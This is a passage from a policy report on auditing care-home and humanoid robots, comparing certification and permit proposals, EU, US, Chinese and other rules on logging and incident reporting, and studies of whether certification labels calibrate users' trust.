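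They also propose recording signed assessments on the Cardano blockchain. They acknowledge that this can reveal later changes to a record but not whether the assessor was competent. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, warn that dishonest developers can exploit loopholes in technical verification of AI and gain trust they don't deserve. A care home might see a verified record and assume that the robot is safe.

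The consequences of an incident depend on its severity class, from S1 (the mildest) to S3. An S1 event goes into the log and counts against the robot. An S2 event, such as a near miss, automatically suspends the permit. An S3 event revokes it, and someone must report the incident. If a robot's performance falls below the permit's conditions, it automatically loses one level of autonomy and its permit is suspended. It is unclear whether a suspended robot has to stop work or may continue at the lower level.

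Automatic suspension prevents a manager from keeping a dangerous robot running because the home is short of staff. But it works only if somebody reports the incident. In the wrong-cup case that would be the nurse, who would know that reporting it meant she and her colleagues had to carry the drinks themselves. The scheme could reduce the temptation to keep quiet by letting the robot return to work sooner after a near miss that staff report than after one that an auditor finds later.

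### A certificate before release

Perlo and colleagues want national bodies to require that every embodied AI system pass safety evaluations and obtain a certificate before public use. Each system would have a model card that describes its training, its results on safety benchmarks, the maker's safety measures and the places it was designed for. Governments could then forbid its use anywhere else. They could also require robots to identify themselves remotely, as drones do in some countries.

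The requirements would depend on the risk, so a children's toy would face easier tests than a self-driving limousine. Audits of manufacturers and developers would enforce them. Perlo and colleagues suggest that a national laboratory or private companies could do the testing. They also mention a stricter option, in which governments would allow only systems quantifiably proved safe.

Compulsory certification would cover makers who would never volunteer for an audit. But the proposal is a policy recommendation, so it doesn't specify the tests or the passing scores. A model card is also too general to settle a case like the wrong cup. It might list the robot as suitable for care homes and give its accuracy at reading labels as 98%, but the care home still wouldn't know whether the robot reads the label before it chooses a cup.

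| | Lucaj and colleagues | Eide and Holt | Perlo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is audited | A robotic system and its governance | The model, the whole robot and its work at one site | Each robotic system, plus its maker and developers |
| When | Across the life cycle, from an early stage | Before use and then continuously | Before public use |
| By whom | No accredited certification exists yet | AI laboratory or benchmark group, accredited body, site operator | National laboratory or private testers |
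| Evidence | Compliance evidence, some of it from simulation | Benchmark scores, ability scores and supervised hours | Safety evaluations and a model card |
| Consequence | Improvements to the system and support for compliance | A permit that incidents can suspend or revoke | No public use without a certificate |

A country could combine the proposals by requiring Perlo and colleagues' certificate, using criteria like Lucaj and colleagues' to decide who gets one, and leaving the care home to run a site trial like Eide and Holt's.

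### The robot gets a new planner

Suppose the maker responds to the wrong-cup incident by replacing planner 4.1 with planner 4.2, which reads every label before it chooses a cup. The arm software, the robot's body and the care home stay the same.

Eide and Holt's scheme would clearly require a new model test before the robot used planner 4.2, because the test applies to one version. The certificate should need at least a partial review too, since it covers the complete robot and the robot has changed, but Eide and Holt don't state which updates would trigger a review. The permit allows updates only as numbered releases that have passed regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that a change hasn't broken anything. Eide and Holt don't specify whether the robot keeps its supervised hours after such a release. If it does, it could work at A3 based on supervised hours completed with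 a different planner.

An auditor following Lucaj and colleagues' approach would treat the update as part of the robot's life cycle. The maker would have to revise its risk assessment before releasing it, and post-market monitoring would show whether the change worked. The amount of retesting would depend on what the new planner does in that care home.

Perlo and colleagues' proposal is the least definite about when an update would end a certificate. The certificate comes before deployment, and they set no rule for ending it. The old model card would be wrong as soon as the planner changed, so the maker should at least have to revise it. They do ask who should be liable when a new model runs on existing hardware, and they point to Chinese rules on remote software updates for self-driving cars, which officials introduced because updates can contain bugs or conceal defects.

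Testing only the planner would not be enough because errors can spread from one part of a robot to the next, as Yang and colleagues explain. Even a correct change to the planner can cause errors in other parts. Planner 4.2 may command the arm to turn a cup so that the camera can see its label, although the arm software has only been used to pick cups up and put them down. The robot could then spill hot tea on a resident even if the new planner had passed every written question about labels.

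### Can a robot be certified once?

A single certificate makes sense for a product that stays the same. If a laboratory finds that a door lock withstands a certain force, other locks of the same design and materials should too. Robot makers could argue that the same holds for a robot with a fixed model, and that it should need a new certificate only when they change it.

But the rest of the robot and its surroundings can change even when the model is fixed. Owotogbe and colleagues note that evidence of robustness can go out of date when the model, the incoming data or the conditions of use change. In the care home, gripper pads wear smooth, a new supplier prints labels in smaller type, and a resident who could drink anything develops a swallowing disorder. If a supplier updates a rented model without notice, the robot's maker may not know that it has changed.

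Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements for robustness audits from earlier research and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81.2% of the ratings, and their comments led the researchers to add a requirement about outside components and suppliers. Nobody has yet measured whether these requirements make real audits better.

A certificate can be valid for a particular version of a robot under stated conditions, but not for the robot's whole life. *Towards Auditing AI Systems* (2026) goes further and treats audit criteria as limits that someone must keep checking as a system changes. This describes monitoring well, but someone still has to decide when the results call for a full audit.

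Requiring an audit after every change would also cause harm. If the robot makes 40 deliveries a day and the audit takes 30 days, the robot would make 1,200 deliveries with the faulty planner while the repair waits for approval. The care home could switch the robot off, but a separate permit for each task would be better. The robot could then stop carrying drinks but keep carrying laundry until the auditor has checked planner 4.2.

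A workable rule would match the check to the change:

| Change | Check | When |
|---|---|---|
| New battery display | Confirm that nothing else changed | At the next scheduled audit |
| New planner or arm software | Regression tests and staged deliveries | Before the robot uses it for risky tasks |
| New cup labels or a new kind of care need | Staged deliveries of the affected items | Before the change takes effect |
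| New building | Site trial | Before the robot works there unsupervised |
| Near miss, or a rise in interventions | Investigation and a new audit of the affected task | Immediately |

The maker shouldn't decide alone which row applies, because it saves money by calling a new planner a minor update. An auditor could compare hashes of the old and new software to see which parts have changed. Better tests would also help, and the benchmark *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026) covers upgrade safety, governance and recovery.

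### What repeated audits cost

Small firms have good reason to worry about the resources that testing requires. Owotogbe and colleagues note that thorough robustness tests can take a lot of computing, time and equipment, which limits how much testing anyone does and so how strong the evidence is.

In an invented example, a full audit costs €40,000 and a maker updates its robots every month, so auditing every update would cost €480,000 a year. That is €24,000 per robot for a firm with 20 robots in use, but only €240 per robot for a firm with 2,000. If only two of the updates need a full audit and the other ten need a €4,000 check, the total falls to €120,000. The small firm then pays €6,000 per robot, still 100 times the €60 that the large firm pays.

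A large maker can't spread the cost of site trials as it can the price of a model test, because the cost rises with the number of sites. If an employee on €25 an hour has to watch the robot throughout the 400 hours, each trial costs €10,000, and 50 care homes would spend €500,000 in total. For a private home, the wait might be a bigger problem than the money. If the home also needed 400 hours and someone could supervise for two hours a day, the trial would take 200 days.

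One reply is that audits can save money if they start early. *Pragmatic auditing* suggests that its early audit of GARMI's vision software could reduce later compliance costs, but the project was still in research, so there was no saving to measure yet. The argument is most convincing for records, which cost little to keep from the start. It is much weaker for staged deliveries, which somebody has to repeat after each major update, however early the first audit was.

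Another reply is to set lighter audit requirements for lower-risk uses, as Perlo and colleagues propose. A small firm whose robot carries laundry would then avoid most of the cost, but a small firm whose robot brings drinks to people with swallowing disorders would not. Lucaj and colleagues also favour audits that suit the context over a single procedure for everyone, and they offer their framework to organisations that have few resources and can't yet rely on agreed standards.

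Public bodies can also do some of the work once for many firms. For example, *Autonome Inspektionsroboter*, from the Innovation-Sandbox für Künstliche Intelligenz, is a free guide to how the AI Act and EU machinery law apply to inspection robots. Guides like this reduce legal fees, but firms still have to pay for testing. Robot makers that rent the same language model could share the cost of the basic model test, as long as each still tested the model in its own robot.

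Perlo and colleagues write that competition may push firms to release products too early, though they also consider whether the market could make such rules unnecessary, since a maker with a good safety record might sell more robots. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* observes that a facility manager who distrusts an AI system switches it off, so a maker that skips an audit to save money may lose the customer. But a care home can react only to mistakes its staff notice.

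Giving every firm the same tests but charging according to turnover, with public money or larger makers' fees covering the difference, would be safer than exempting small firms. Exemption would be the simplest way to protect them, but a resident can choke on a drink from a small firm's robot as easily as on one from a large firm's.

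## What laws and standards already require

No country has made any of these three schemes law. A care home that buys a robot today has to rely on product rules, accident-reporting rules and technical standards. An auditor needs to know whether each of these requires a record, an examination by an outsider, incident reports, or an audit of what the robot did after its sale. Technical standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

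### The EU's AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a system can qualify in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring people or deciding who gets public benefits. Annex I lists product laws. An AI system qualifies under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex III does not list fetching drinks, so the care-home robot is high-risk only if it qualifies under Annex I.

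Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. It sets detailed minimum contents for these logs only if the system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. A robot maker could therefore comply without storing the system prompt or the plans that the planner rejected. The maker and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

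After the sale, the maker must collect and analyse data on the system's performance. It must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if the incident may have caused a death. A deployer that notices such an incident must tell the maker immediately. Until the maker has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In the wrong-cup case, that rule would stop the maker from replacing planner 4.1 before anyone had examined it.

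However, the rule would not apply to the wrong cup, which was a near miss, because the Act defines a serious incident by the harm that results. This includes death and serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment. If the nurse had been out of the room and Mrs Ellis had choked, the robot's maker would have had to report it, provided the robot was classed as high-risk.

The Act requires little outside examination. For most of the uses in Annex III, makers assess their own systems before sale. Authorities can demand documents and, under some conditions, source code, but they don't have to routinely check how a system behaves in use.

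### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Physical AI*, an overview by the law firm CMS, gives the new dates for the high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. CMS finished the overview in June, before those dates were binding. The law took effect on 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

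The change to machinery matters more for robots, because most of them count as machinery. Sidley, writing before the reform's final adoption, explains that machinery moves from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly to products in Section B, so the rules on logging, monitoring and serious incidents will apply to these robots only if the European Commission adds equivalent requirements to machinery law. Sidley notes that the Commission may do this through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it can adopt under an existing law, but that there is little guidance on how this would work.

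The full set of duties still applies to a robot with a use listed in Annex III. For example, a humanoid would probably be high-risk if it interviewed job applicants, but not if it carried boxes. CMS expected the Commission's guidance on classification by the end of 2026.

Medical devices stay in Section A, so a surgical robot may need two different assessments. According to Sidley, software that limits the force of a surgical arm may arguably belong to the machinery part, while software that recognises tissue is much more likely to be part of the medical device.

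### The Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It applies to machines that makers place on the market from that date, so a robot the care home bought in 2026 stays under the old rules.

Annex III of this regulation (a different list from the AI Act's Annex III) contains two rules on records. The first requires machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy to be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of software that performs a safety function, and the data must be kept for one year. The second requires a log of interventions and of each version of safety software uploaded after the sale, which must remain available for five years after the upload. Both records are only for showing a national authority that the machine complies, and the authority must give reasons for its request, so Mrs Ellis's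 family could not use these rules to demand the log.

The one-year rule is also narrow because it covers safety functions, such as stopping the arm when a person comes too close. In the sample log of the wrong-cup case, the rule clearly covers only the entry recording that the safety stop was working. The maker could argue that it need not keep the image of the cups, the care plan or the chosen plan, because choosing a cup is an ordinary task and not a safety function. It is also debatable whether a robot is "self-evolving" if its model learned from data in the factory but no longer changes.

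Under the regulation, most makers assess their own machines, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. Perlo and colleagues write that notified bodies, which are outside organisations that EU countries designate to assess products, test whether machines meet the regulation's safety requirements. This outside assessment is compulsory only for a short list of products. The list includes machines with self-evolving, machine-learning systems that perform safety functions, and for those machines the assessment covers only those systems. If a robot has a conventional safety stop and a language model that only plans errands, its maker may be able to approve the whole robot without an outside assessment.

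When a notified body is involved, it usually examines a sample design or the maker's quality system. If the maker chooses the quality-system route, the notified body returns for periodic audits and may make unannounced visits. These audits cover how the maker designs and builds its robots, and don't require anyone to visit the places where the robots are used, such as a care home.

The regulation has one requirement that an auditor could apply to a robot's conduct: a self-evolving machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". This works well for a robot arm that welds car doors. But the maker of a robot that accepts any spoken request might define its task as "fetching items for residents", and bringing the wrong cup would then be within the defined task. The auditor would still need a more exact criterion, such as the rule about labels.

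Makers must tell the authorities when they find that a machine presents a risk, but the regulation does not require them to report every accident. For products that consumers use, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires makers to report accidents that cause death or serious effects on health. This requirement would matter most for humanoids in private homes.

Someone other than the maker can also acquire these duties. According to CMS, a "substantial modification" may make the company that installs a robot count as its manufacturer. If the care home made a change the maker had not planned for, such as connecting a different language model to its robot, and this created a new hazard, the home might have to assess the robot's safety itself.

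### Six months or one year?

A maker that keeps all the data for a year satisfies both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, which requires one year. Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act require makers and deployers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Perlo and colleagues describe the two laws' periods as contradictory, but the AI Act's six months is only a minimum.

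The two rules also cover different data. The AI Act covers logs of a high-risk system's events in general, while the one-year machinery rule covers the decisions of safety software. Since the Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, many robots will have to follow only the machinery rule. Neither rule clearly requires a record of the planner's choice of cup, which is the main problem for an auditor.

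A conflict with privacy law is more plausible. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to delete personal data that they no longer need. Neither law specifies exactly how long to keep video of a resident's bedroom, so the care home has to decide which recordings an investigation might need and write down its reasons.

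The six-month minimum for keeping logs can also be too short. If a relative complains in September about a delivery in February, a care home that deleted the log after six months could not show it to the auditor.

### EU rules that help an auditor indirectly

The EU's Data Act may help an auditor more than the AI Act does. Under the Data Act, a robot that sends data over a network is a "connected product", and CMS explains that users are entitled to the data their use generates. Since 12 September 2026, makers have also had to design new products so that users can access that data. The care home counts as a user and can have the data sent to someone else, such as an auditor it has hired.

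This weakens the maker's control over evidence, but the maker can still take steps to protect trade secrets. The right also covers only raw and lightly processed data, such as camera images and motor positions, not information that the maker's software infers from them. A supplier could argue that a planner's rejected plans are inferred information. The auditor might then get the camera image of two cups on the trolley but not the rejected plan to read both labels.

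The Cyber Resilience Act requires incident reports only for security. Since 11 September 2026, makers of connected products have had to report security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with deadlines of 24 and 72 hours. A wrong delivery doesn't need a report unless someone hacked the robot. From 11 December 2027, makers will also need a software bill of materials, a list of the components in their software. If two robots make the same mistake, an auditor could use these lists to check whether they use the same label reader.

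Medical device law requires the most. Makers must report malfunctions that "might have led" to death or a serious decline in someone's health, which can include near misses. For most devices that carry more than a low risk, a notified body audits the maker at least once a year and makes an unannounced audit at least once every five years. The maker of the care-home robot doesn't have to report the wrong cup, because it sold the robot as a machine that fetches things. It probably would have had to if it had sold the robot as a device for managing swallowing disorders, though the danger to Mrs Ellis would have been the same.

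### Vehicles

Recorders became compulsory in cars before they did in robots. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the EU has needed an event data recorder, which saves speed, braking and similar values from the seconds around a crash. The United States regulates the contents of these recorders but doesn't require carmakers to fit them. In December 2024 its regulator, NHTSA, increased the pre-crash data that recorders must save from five seconds to 20, and from two readings a second to ten.

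UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a second recorder because a crash recorder doesn't necessarily show whether the person or the software was driving. The second recorder stores the times at which the automated system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. An auditor of a partly teleoperated robot needs the same information, but no robot law requires the robot to record it.

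Under a 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles, the authority that approves a vehicle audits the maker's safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding and controlling risks. The authority also assesses the maker's safety evidence and has the vehicle tested. After approval, the maker must report on how its vehicles perform in use.

The United Nations has been preparing similar rules for automated driving worldwide. In January 2026 its working party on automated vehicles adopted the drafts and sent them to the UN forum on vehicle regulations, which scheduled its decision for June. A new UN regulation normally takes at least six months to enter into force after a vote, so a regulation approved in June would not have bound any carmaker before 2027. The drafts combine an audit of the safety management system with a safety case, track and road tests, and reports from vehicles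 in use.

This arrangement is stricter than Waymo's voluntary reviews by TÜV SÜD because a public authority can refuse approval. But the management audit still covers procedures. Evidence of how the vehicles behave comes from tests before approval and the maker's own reports afterwards.

In the United States, NHTSA's order on crash reporting requires no audit before sale, but companies must report the most serious crashes of automated vehicles within five days (until June 2025 the deadline was one day). NHTSA can then investigate. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into reports that Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses, and in December Waymo recalled its software. This comes close to a formal audit of conduct, because an outsider compared what the cars did with an existing traffic law and the company had to respond. But reported incidents prompted the investigation, and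 NHTSA doesn't examine a random sample of journeys each year.

Perlo and colleagues also discuss AV STEP, a proposed American programme in which companies would share details of how they develop and operate automated vehicles. They consider it a promising model for other robots but say it is unclear which regulator would run a programme for those robots.

Unlike the other vehicle laws, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn the causes and prevent repeats, without assigning blame. Winfield and colleagues recommended keeping investigation separate from blame for robot accidents too, but the Act covers only vehicles.

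### China's proposed standards for humanoids

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) plans more specific rules for humanoid robots, but they are at a very early stage. Its notice *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), dated 2 December, proposes nine mandatory national standards and invites comments from 3 to 9 December. The projects have not yet been approved. According to N1's *Kina uvodi etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026), the ministry is asking whether to begin drafting, and there is no legal text yet to comment on.

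Each project has 18 months for drafting. If the ministry approved them in December 2026, the drafts would be due around the middle of 2028. Makers would have to comply only after the final standards took effect.

One of the nine standards concerns ethics. In *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, 周 and 张 (2026) write that the planned standard would require a robot to signal that it is a robot whenever it is switched on, get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact, and avoid encouraging emotional dependence. It would also cover how responsibility is traced and require every robot to have a unique code that nobody can alter. According to Global Times (2026), the standard would define the responsibilities of developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers.

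These last points come closest to an audit. A permanent code would prove which robot a log came from, which matters if a care home has five identical robots and one serves the wrong drink. But the code wouldn't record what the robot did. None of these accounts explains how the standard would trace responsibility, or whether a robot would have to store its decisions.

Another of the nine standards might fill that gap. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) lists "sistemas de registro" among their subjects, which could mean either systems that record data or systems that register robots. A compulsory data recorder would be much more useful to an auditor than a register of robots.

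The privacy rules could also remove evidence. The plan would require data to be deleted within set time limits, and all data to be irreversibly destroyed when a robot is scrapped. A maker could then lawfully scrap a robot after an accident and destroy everything stored on it. The drafters could prevent this by suspending deletion during investigations. According to N1, the main drafters include the humanoid makers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot, along with a standards institute and Peking University. The makers know the technology best, but they also have an interest in how much their robots must record.

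Identity codes are further along than the ethics standard. In May 2026 a committee under MIIT launched a platform that tracks humanoid robots from production to scrapping. It had already assigned codes to more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies, according to Global Times' *‘ID cards’ for humanoid robots to strengthen domestic industry* (2026). In November the ministry proposed extending the codes to all kinds of robots and invited comments until 5 December. IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码* (2026) notes that the coding standard is only recommended, but becomes binding in practice once an official rule requires companies to use it.

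A complete register would show how many robots of each model exist, but not how many hours they worked. Even the total is uncertain now. A ministry official said China produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, well above the analysts' estimates of worldwide shipments for the same period. The difference is large, though some of it may be due to robots being shipped months after they are made.

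A draft Chinese guideline from August proposes at least 100 key standards for the humanoid robot industry by 2028, including methods for testing and grading robots' abilities, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The science ministry has also issued ethical guidelines for robot research, but these are not a mandatory product standard, according to N1.

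### The United States, South Korea and Japan

The United States has no general federal law that requires robots to log their decisions or undergo outside audits. Whether an accident must be reported depends on who gets hurt and what kind of product the robot is. An employer must report a worker's death to the workplace-safety regulator within eight hours, and a worker's amputation, loss of an eye or hospital admission within 24 hours. These rules would not apply to Mrs Ellis, because she is a resident rather than a worker.

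Makers of consumer products have 24 hours to report information suggesting that a defect could create a substantial hazard, even if nobody has been hurt. Medical device makers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would probably cause death or serious injury if they happened again. The rule on malfunctions helps explain why Alemzadeh and colleagues had so many surgical robot malfunctions to count. No such rule covers a care-home robot that is neither a consumer product nor a medical device, so nobody can count its near misses in the same way.

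South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI in listed fields, such as health care and transport, must manage its risks, arrange human oversight and keep documents showing that they did so. An auditor could learn from these documents which safeguards the company planned, but not what a robot did. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

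Since November 2023, Korea has allowed delivery robots on pavements if they pass a safety certification, and their operators must carry insurance. The certification tests how the robot moves in public, for example whether it crosses roads safely. This is an external examination of the robot's behaviour, but it takes place before the robot goes into service.

Japan requires less. Since April 2023, operators have been able to run small delivery robots on pavements at up to 6 km/h after notifying the local public safety commission. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes the technology and has no penalties for companies.

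### Voluntary standards

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition covers risk assessment, protective measures and stopping functions, and includes much of the earlier guidance on robots that work beside people. In the EU, makers that follow a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, get a presumption of conformity. This means authorities assume their product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. CMS reported in June 2026 that the new ISO 10218 was not yet on that list, so following it doesn't give makers the presumption, though they can still use it as evidence of good engineering.

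ISO 13482 applies more directly to the care-home robot. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and a revision widens this to service robots. Sources disagree about which edition is current. Perlo and colleagues cite one from 2025, while others treat the 2014 edition as current and the revision as a draft. Anyone reading a certificate needs to know which edition it refers to, because Perlo and colleagues describe the newer text as emphasising reliable sensors, managing uncertainty and checking decisions with more than one kind of sensor. A robot that compared a printed label with an electronic tag would be doing what that text recommends.

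Humanoids raise a problem that these standards were not written for. Cutting the power is usually the safest way to stop a robot arm, but a two-legged robot without power falls over and may land on someone. An ISO group has been drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. The draft standard concerns physical safety, so it would help decide how a humanoid should stop beside Mrs Ellis, but not whether it should give her the cup.

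IEEE 7001 is a transparency standard from an engineers' association, written by a group that Winfield chaired. It defines levels from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences, including users, certifiers and accident investigators. For investigators, level 0 means no transparency, and the higher levels require increasingly useful records, up to a log of the system's decisions and the reasons for them. The draft ethical black box standard would be one way to provide such a log.

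A buyer can state in a contract the level that a robot must reach for investigators, and an assessor can later check whether it does. But IEEE 7001 doesn't set one minimum level for all robots. A maker could claim to have assessed its robot under the standard even if it scored 1 for investigators, so the claim means little without the score. Even a high level shows only that the log contains reasons, which may not be the true ones.

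ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission have also worked on a standard for AI system logs, ISO/IEC 24970, which circulated as a draft in 2025. It is meant to give AI systems a common way to describe and store events. It could supply some of the detail that Article 12 of the AI Act leaves out, especially if the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard. It would work best for robots with an added list of what to log, such as images, retrieved memory and motor commands.

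### Which rules require what

The table separates binding rules from voluntary ones. A "conduct audit" is an outsider's routine examination of what the product did after it was sold.

| Instrument | Status | Record | Outside examination | Incident reports | Conduct audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028; mostly indirect for machinery | Event logs, at least six months | Some systems | Serious harm | No |
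| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding from 20 January 2027 | Safety decisions, one year; safety software versions, five years | Self-evolving safety systems and a few other products | Risks that the maker finds, not every accident | No |
| EU medical device law | Binding | Technical files and data from use | Most devices above low risk | Serious harm and some near misses | No, but yearly audits of the maker |
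| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | Binding | Driving data | Tests and an audit of safety management | Yes | No, but makers report on vehicles in use |
| UN drafts on automated driving | Not binding before 2027 | Driving data | Tests and an audit of safety management | Yes | No, but makers would report on vehicles in use |
| NHTSA crash order | Binding | Crash reports only | No | Yes | No, but NHTSA can investigate |
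| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Binding since January 2026 | Documents on safeguards | Not routinely | No general duty for robots | No |
| South Korea's pavement-robot rules | Binding | No decision log | Certification before use | No routine reports to the certifier | No |
| China's humanoid ethics standard | Proposed project without a text | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 | Voluntary | No full decision log | Only if the maker or buyer arranges it | No | No |
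| IEEE 7001 | Voluntary | Depends on the chosen level | Optional assessment | No | No |

None of the rules in force requires a conduct audit. Authorities can investigate after an accident or a complaint, and in medicine and driving they or their appointed bodies also examine the maker. But if a robot serves the wrong drink once a month and a nurse steps in each time, it could work for years without any outsider having to check its deliveries.

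A care home that wants such an audit has to put it in the purchase contract. The contract could require the maker to keep every entry in the sample log for a year, report near misses within a week, and let an outside auditor stage deliveries twice a year. A large chain could probably get those terms, but a single home buying one robot might have to accept the maker's standard contract.

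## Whether audits give users warranted trust

Suppose a care home gets those contract terms, and the auditor finds that the home's robot brought the right drink in 196 of 200 staged deliveries. The finding protects Mrs Ellis only if it changes what people do, for example if nurses start checking the cups the robot tends to confuse.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) uses a common definition, that people trust an agent if they expect it to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trustworthiness is a property of the robot, and depends on how well it does what the person needs. Reliance is behaviour, such as not checking the label on a drink before the robot hands it over.

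People can rely on a robot they don't trust. A nurse may doubt the robot but still let it deliver drinks because the care home is short of staff. When Tausch and colleagues asked people how much money they would hand to a financial adviser, trust explained only 24% of the variation in the amounts.

Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the robot is in a given situation. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes calibration as aligning people's trust with what a model can do. Suppose the robot got all 150 deliveries with dry labels right, but only 46 of 50 with wet ones. A nurse with calibrated trust would check every cup with a wet label. She would probably also check Mrs Ellis's drinks when the label is dry, because by the 3/T rule, 150 correct deliveries still leave an error rate of 2% plausible. She wouldn't need to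 check when the robot brings someone's slippers.

Trust can also be calibrated by luck. A resident might trust a reliable robot only because it has a kind voice, and she would trust a dangerous robot with the same voice just as much. Her trust is warranted only if it rests on evidence that would probably have been different if the robot were unreliable.

### The argument for audits

The case that audits provide this evidence has three premises:

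1. The audit result tracks how reliable the robot is.
2. Users learn the result and understand what it covers.
3. Users adjust their reliance to fit the result.

If all three are true, users have better grounds for their trust. A direct test would give people real audit results for good and bad robots, then measure whether they relied more on the good ones. We have found no such experiment. The available experiments test parts of the argument, and most use AI on a screen rather than robots.

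### How much a pass reveals

Whether passing an audit indicates that a robot is reliable depends on what the auditor tested and for how long. Eide and Holt's 400-hour trial would pass 91% of robots that need interventions at half the permitted rate, but also 41% of those that need them at twice the permitted rate. If makers submit equal numbers of each, 69% of the robots that pass are the more reliable kind (0.91/(0.91 + 0.41)). If only one in five submitted robots is the more reliable kind, the share falls to 36%.

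A 4,000-hour trial that passes 99% of the good robots and 1% of the bad ones does much better. Even if only one robot in five is good, 96% of those that pass are good. A user who sees only the word "passed" can't tell which of the two trials the robot took. If the auditor reviewed only the maker's procedures, there may be no pass rates for calculating what share of passing robots are good.

### What people think a label covers

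Most users will see a certification label rather than the audit report behind it. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people about an existing Swiss label for digital services. The label is based on 35 audit criteria in four groups: security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. Eleven interviewees thought the security criteria covered what they had in mind, but only two thought the same of the criteria for fair user interaction.

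Some interviewees also noticed that the label didn't show how often the AI was right, and warned that it could lead to "blind trust". A care-home robot could probably earn such a label by encrypting its video and treating users equally, even if it brought the wrong cup.

Tausch and colleagues cite a similar problem from the early days of online shopping, when a seal for a website's business and security practices raised customers' expectations of the products. The gap between what a seal certifies and what people take it to mean may be widest for the most technical evidence. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that people wanted verification more than anything else the seals covered, even though they understood the seals for it least.

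### Do labels change trust?

Scharowski and colleagues also surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, who matched the population in age and gender. Each chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations. They rated their trust from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and then rated the same AI again as if it had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for low-stakes uses.

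The researchers report effect sizes (Hedges' g) of 0.27 to 0.51 for trust and willingness to use the AI, which they call small to medium. These values appear to compare the average change with how much the changes varied between people. The nine-point rise is only about 0.3 standard deviations of the original ratings.

Being asked twice may also have led people to think the label should matter. Tausch and colleagues avoided this by showing each person only one adviser. They asked 520 people recruited in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it to let an adviser invest. The adviser was an AI without quality assurance, an AI certified by the testing company TÜV, an AI mathematically proven to function correctly, or a certified human.

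Average trust in the three AI advisers was 3.16, 3.06 and 3.04 out of 5, in that order. Quality assurance explained 0.3% of the variation in trust, which was not statistically significant. The average investment rose from €51,673 with no assurance to €56,020 with the proof, but this difference could easily be due to chance. People felt they understood the AI with the proof better (3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95), although the study had not explained the proof in much detail. That could be dangerous if people check a robot less because they believe they know how it works.

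The participants then learned that their investment had either gained 10% or lost 3% a year. This made a very large difference to trust (1.25 standard deviations), even though the researchers had told them that the market was partly responsible. The outcome affected trust far more than a certificate or a proof did. In a care home, one dropped cup might likewise affect trust more than an audit of 200 deliveries.

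Both studies used imaginary situations with nothing at stake. Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals generally didn't affect trust, but did when people trusted the institution that issued them, which may help explain why results differ. The auditor's independence may therefore matter to users as well as to the quality of the audit.

Users' experience with a system may soon affect their trust more than a certification label does. The vendor OwnYourAI summarises an online study in which 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestation. Certification raised their trust at first, but after they had used the AI, its reliability mattered most. Poor performance disappointed people more when the system was certified. If the summary is accurate, a label influences users most before they have seen the robot work, when they are also least able to notice that the label is wrong.

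### Do people rely on the right system?

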